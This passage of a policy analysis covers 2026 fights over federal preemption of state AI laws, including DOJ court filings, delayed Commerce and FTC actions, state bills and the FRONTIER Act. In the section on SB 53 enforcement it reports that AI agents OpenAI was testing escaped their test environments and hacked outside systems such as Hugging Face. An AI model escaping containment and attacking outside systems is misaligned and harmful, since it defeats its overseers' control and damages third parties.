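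If it is unconstitutional to make companies watch for unequal results, the federal rule is open to the same challenge. Some conservatives would welcome that. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such rules are compatible with equal protection, and it still has not. The department's argument is therefore serious, but winning with it may require the courts to unsettle a large part of American civil rights law.

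The second part concerns an exemption for certain uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the act did not count as discrimination. The department argues that a state cannot ban discrimination and then permit the kinds it favors. This argument has become stronger since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions. But the exemption was narrower than the quoted words suggest. It covered AI used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and inviting more people to apply for a job is different from choosing among them by race. A court that still objected could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

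Neither part would help much against California. SB 53 contains no rule about discrimination, so the department could not use this theory against it and probably could not use the Civil Rights Act to join a company's lawsuit over it.

### Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification"

The department's other filing concerned a Minnesota law that, since 1 August 2026, has barred website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. The penalty can reach $500,000, and a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

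On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without joining the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the department took no side on whether the judge should block the law. The department argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The federal Take It Down Act, for example, requires platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but does not require them to stop users from creating the images. Gizmodo quotes the department's warning that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures". The Associate Attorney General, who is also vice chair of the Task Force, signed the statement.

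Minnesota's legislators passed the law almost unanimously, and the state defends it partly as a way to fight AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Some conservative commentators had expected the administration to leave such popular laws alone. The department criticized the law in court but did not ask the judge to block it.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals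 Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

This result is more significant than the pause in Colorado because this time the state opposed the hold. But the judges gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the department's statement made a difference. The hold is also temporary, and the judges could still uphold the law.

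### The missing list of "onerous" laws

Three documents were due under the order on 11 March: Commerce's evaluation, its notice on broadband money and the FTC's statement on deception. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that none had appeared by 24 April, so claims that Commerce published its evaluation in March are wrong. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months, and Commerce did not respond to Axios' questions.

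The evaluation was probably still unpublished well after April. A Commerce official told Congress on 30 June that a review was still under way. The broadband notice, which is supposed to apply the evaluation's list of onerous laws, had not come out by late September.

The delay matters because other parts of the order depend on the list. Without the list, the FCC's 90-day period had not started, so the FCC had not missed any deadline as of April. States also cannot tell which of their laws might cost them money. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case without waiting for the list.

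Axios called these "tough assignments on a tight timeline", since the agencies needed new policies that could survive in court. That seems a fair explanation for a delay of a few weeks. A longer delay could also mean that Commerce does not want to publish a list that would annoy Republican states with their own AI laws, though no official has said so.

### The broadband money

NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, announced on 6 March that it would miss its deadline for guidance on the non-deployment funds. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the guidance was to cover how states could spend about $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. NTIA head Arielle Roth said she wanted more time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials.

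Members of a House subcommittee questioned Roth about the delay on 30 June. She promised guidance on the money "this summer" but said "no final decision" had been made on the AI notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She also saw a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI. NTIA would need to show roughly that connection to defend an AI condition in court. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

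NTIA released part of its guidance on 3 September. States can propose more broadband construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds missed. The agency left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) describes no AI condition on the new round. A day later, NTIA said the rest of the guidance would not come right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

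So far the delay has affected every state, whatever its AI laws. Republican senators have also pressed for the money. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, for example, wants to let states spend some of it on precision agriculture. With an AI condition in place, NTIA could pay the states that have no onerous AI laws. Until the agency decides, states with AI laws still risk losing the money, and the administration's allies have to wait too.

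In June, California and Illinois were the only states without approval for their main construction plans. Representative Nanette Barragán asked whether Roth had been told to slow California down, which Roth denied. The state's November dispute over the telecommunications conditions on its construction money did not stem from a penalty for SB 53 or any other AI law.

### The FTC's proposed statement

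The FTC told Axios in April that its statement would come out "very soon". It published a proposed version on 1 July. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal mentions Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

The proposal relies on implied preemption, on the theory that a company could not obey both the state law and the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Suppose a state makes a developer change a model's accurate answers to avoid unequal results, and the developer then presents the changed answers as accurate. The developer would be deceiving its customers in order to obey the state. If it cannot avoid that conflict, federal law overrides the state law.

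The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected to the proposal, and the theory looks weak. A developer can usually avoid deceiving customers by telling them that it has adjusted the model. It is also hard to say what a "truthful output" is when a model scores job applicants. The score predicts how well someone will do the job, and an employer who replaces a biased prediction with a better one has not hidden a fact from anyone.

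Even a final statement would not void a state law. It would explain how the FTC reads the statute, but judges could read it differently. A company could still cite the statement when challenging a state law, and a cautious legislature might avoid passing a law that the FTC had described as preempted. The theory does not fit SB 53, which does not require developers to change their models' outputs.

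### Suing over the order itself

No state appears to have sued over the order itself. To bring such a case in federal court, a state must show that the order has caused, or is about to cause, a concrete injury that a ruling could fix. The order gives instructions to federal officials, and telling the Commerce Department to write a report does not by itself cause a state that kind of injury.

The frozen broadband money comes closest to giving a state grounds to sue, because the state could argue that it is losing the use of funds Congress meant it to have. But NTIA has held up the money for every state and says it is being careful about how they spend it, so a state with AI laws would struggle to prove that those laws are the reason. The case would be much easier to make if NTIA refused one state its share because of a specific law.

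Courts sometimes let plaintiffs sue before they lose any money. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued, and a federal judge let them proceed because they had good reason to fear losing funds. An appeals court agreed in 2018 that the funding threat was unconstitutional, despite the order's promise to act "consistent with law." California could try the same argument about its AI laws, but it would have a harder time showing that it is a target as long as Commerce has not listed SB 53.

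## How the states and Congress responded in 2026

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite the order. In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican in the House wrote a bill to override some state AI laws, but neither chamber had passed it by the end of November. By then, the Democratic sponsor wanted to let stronger state laws stand.

### State legislation after the order

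States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group that favors preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the figures. By June 2026 legislators had introduced more bills than in the year before, Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some of the sponsors were Republicans. The article gives no total. Only about one in nine bills became law in 2025, so introductions are a poor guide to how many pass, and the order could still have lowered that share.

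The new bills were often narrower. Legislators concentrated on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. They mostly backed away from broad rules such as holding developers responsible for bias. ABC News traces this retreat to governors who vetoed or derailed earlier bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. That opposition began before Trump's order, which he signed more than a year after Newsom vetoed a broader California safety bill in 2024.

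Connecticut instead enacted SB 5, a broad AI law. On 7 May, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. Among other things, the law requires employers that file mass layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI.

New York and Illinois followed California in regulating the largest AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump signed the order. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May 2026, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the order: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." By July, the sponsors of a bill in Congress had listed SB 315 among the state laws they wanted to displace.

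Both measures closely resemble SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but are stricter in places. They give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and they allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires an independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety policies. The patchwork complaint looks fairly weak for this group of laws, because a developer can write one safety framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours.

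### Pressure on Republican legislators

Axios reported in April that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. Axios described the result as a "whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy.

Utah is the best-known case. In February the White House told legislators there that it opposed HB 286, a Republican bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill did not become law. The pressure probably contributed, but most bills fail in any state, and this one might have failed anyway. The White House's opposition also seems inconsistent with its assurance, reported by ABC News, that it would not target state laws that protect children.

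The White House needs no legal authority to make a phone call, and nobody can challenge the call in court. Such calls work best on Republicans who want to stay on good terms with Trump, which may be why they are least useful against the laws the White House most dislikes, those in California and New York.

### Whether California has enforced SB 53

California does not appear to have enforced SB 53 in the act's first eleven months. The closest case was in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the act.

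Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations. It claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with some blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, *California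 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Johnson's account of the complaint does not mention SB 53, so it is unclear whether the claims rely on the act. SB 53 is relevant because it requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the law firm O’Melveny. But the act's penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size, and its definition of catastrophic risk is hard to meet. Older and more general laws may suit a hacking case better.

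Other states have used general laws too. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June over ChatGPT's effects on users, citing product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A coalition of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of a security breach and said the company may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These laws apply to every kind of business, and the main House bills of 2026 would leave them in place. States could therefore keep suing AI companies under them even if Congress overrode SB 53.

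### The White House's recommendation to Congress

On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendation the order had called for. The four-page document asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the recommendation would bar states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law, or regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

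A statute written this way would almost certainly preempt SB 53, which regulates companies because they develop frontier models. Minnesota's nudification ban is a harder case. The White House wants to stop states from holding companies liable for what their users do, as this ban does, but it also wants to allow child protection laws, and Minnesota defends the ban partly as one. Congress would have to settle conflicts like this in the wording of a bill.

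Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator whose amendment removed the moratorium in 2025, has proposed her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. But a bipartisan House bill got the most attention.

### The June draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on the use or deployment of AI and laws that apply to businesses generally.

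The bipartisan AI draft would have displaced most of California's SB 53. Trahan's office said the draft "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish this from preemption.

The draft would have copied most of SB 53's duties into federal law, including published safety frameworks and the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and let state attorneys general enforce them. It also added independent audits every six months. Regulation of California developers would have weakened little, but the state's legislators would have lost the power to change the rules when they found a problem. That is a substantial loss when AI is changing this quickly.

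The line between development and deployment would also have caused trouble. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a law on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably survive, but one that forces the company to train or test the underlying model differently might not.

Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. NetChoice, a tech industry group, liked the effort overall but complained about the "aggressive auditing regime". The sponsors had presented the draft as a starting point, and seven weeks later they introduced a narrower bill.

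### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Section 9(b) would close three subjects to the states, all of them limited to catastrophic risk:

- what developers must disclose about their risks, tests and safety practices
- outside audits and verification of developers
- reports of safety incidents to government.

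The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they were in force before Congress acted. The sponsors plainly meant the clause to cover SB 53, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws that the clause is "aimed at". But a court would start from the text, which is less clear than the summary.

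If the sponsors' reading held, California would lose SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Its whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall under none of the three subjects. States would also keep general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and control of their own purchases.

In return, the federal rules would be tougher than California's in several ways. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, a judgment SB 53 mostly leaves to the company. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

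The bill would also cover some start-ups that are exempt from the heaviest duties in California's SB 53, which begin at $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act reserves its own heaviest duties, such as retaining a licensed outside organization, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits starting at just $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore have to publish a framework under the federal bill but not under California's law, even though supporters often defend the federal policy as help for start-ups.

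ARI acknowledged that the sponsors had fixed some problems but raised two objections. It said the ban on state laws would begin immediately, while the market for outside auditors would take years to develop. It also objected that the ban would never expire, unlike the three-year version in June. The first objection looks especially strong because the Commerce Department would run the system. The bill gives Commerce 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on licensing auditors, and the department had already missed the order's 90-day deadline for evaluating state laws by months.

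The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal bill but keep more protective ones. Trahan has not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are "more protective".

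SB 53 shows why that is difficult. It requires no audits, so as a whole it looks weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But California would apply its heaviest duties to a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue that has spent $800 million on AI in three years, while the July bill would not count that company as a large developer. If courts compared the laws duty by duty and company by company, parts of SB 53 would survive. If they compared the laws as wholes, all of SB 53 might be preempted. New York and Illinois could more easily defend their 72-hour deadline if Congress kept the 15-day deadline in the June draft.

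California could also avoid the problem by passing a stricter law. Under the July version of the bill it could not.

### Repeal, the defense bill and the White House accord

Representative Doris Matsui and other Democrats have a bill to repeal the order. The bill would leave SB 53 unchanged and remove the order's threat to broadband money, but the Justice Department could still oppose state AI laws in court. The department entered the Colorado case under the Civil Rights Act, which it could use again without an executive order.

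It is unclear whether anyone tried to put preemption into the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That does not rule out a later attempt, because the 2025 attempt began in November, after both chambers had passed their own bills.

In September, Trump signed a one-page accord with six AI companies in which they promise to police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot preempt state law.

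### The parties, the companies and the next Congress

Republicans remain divided, often with federal officials on one side and state officials on the other. The White House wants one national rule, while Republican legislators in Illinois voted for SB 315 and Florida's Republican attorney general is suing OpenAI. Even in Congress, the June draft drew what ABC News called "withering criticism" from important members of both parties.

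Many Democrats will accept federal AI rules but not a limit on what states can add. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that they have also backed a national floor for privacy law, which states could exceed. Trahan's November proposal brings the FRONTIER Act close to a national floor for AI.

The industry is less united than it was in 2025. CCIA still argues for preemption on economic grounds, estimating that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. OpenAI had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, but in August it asked California for more regulation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI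 expects Congress to copy whatever California does.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again. Republicans will no longer have the votes to pass a moratorium through the House on party lines, as they did by one vote in May 2025. Democratic committee chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing, and they can demand answers from the Commerce Department about its missing evaluation and the broadband money.

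They will not be able to make law alone. Trump could veto a repeal of the order, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill setting a federal floor would face the same veto, since Trump has asked for "one Federal Standard" and a floor would not provide one. AI companies might not lobby hard for it, since they would still have to follow the stricter rules in New York and Illinois. A deal is possible if the companies want federal audits and incident reporting for their own sake, but Congress will most likely pass nothing in 2027, leaving SB 53 in force.
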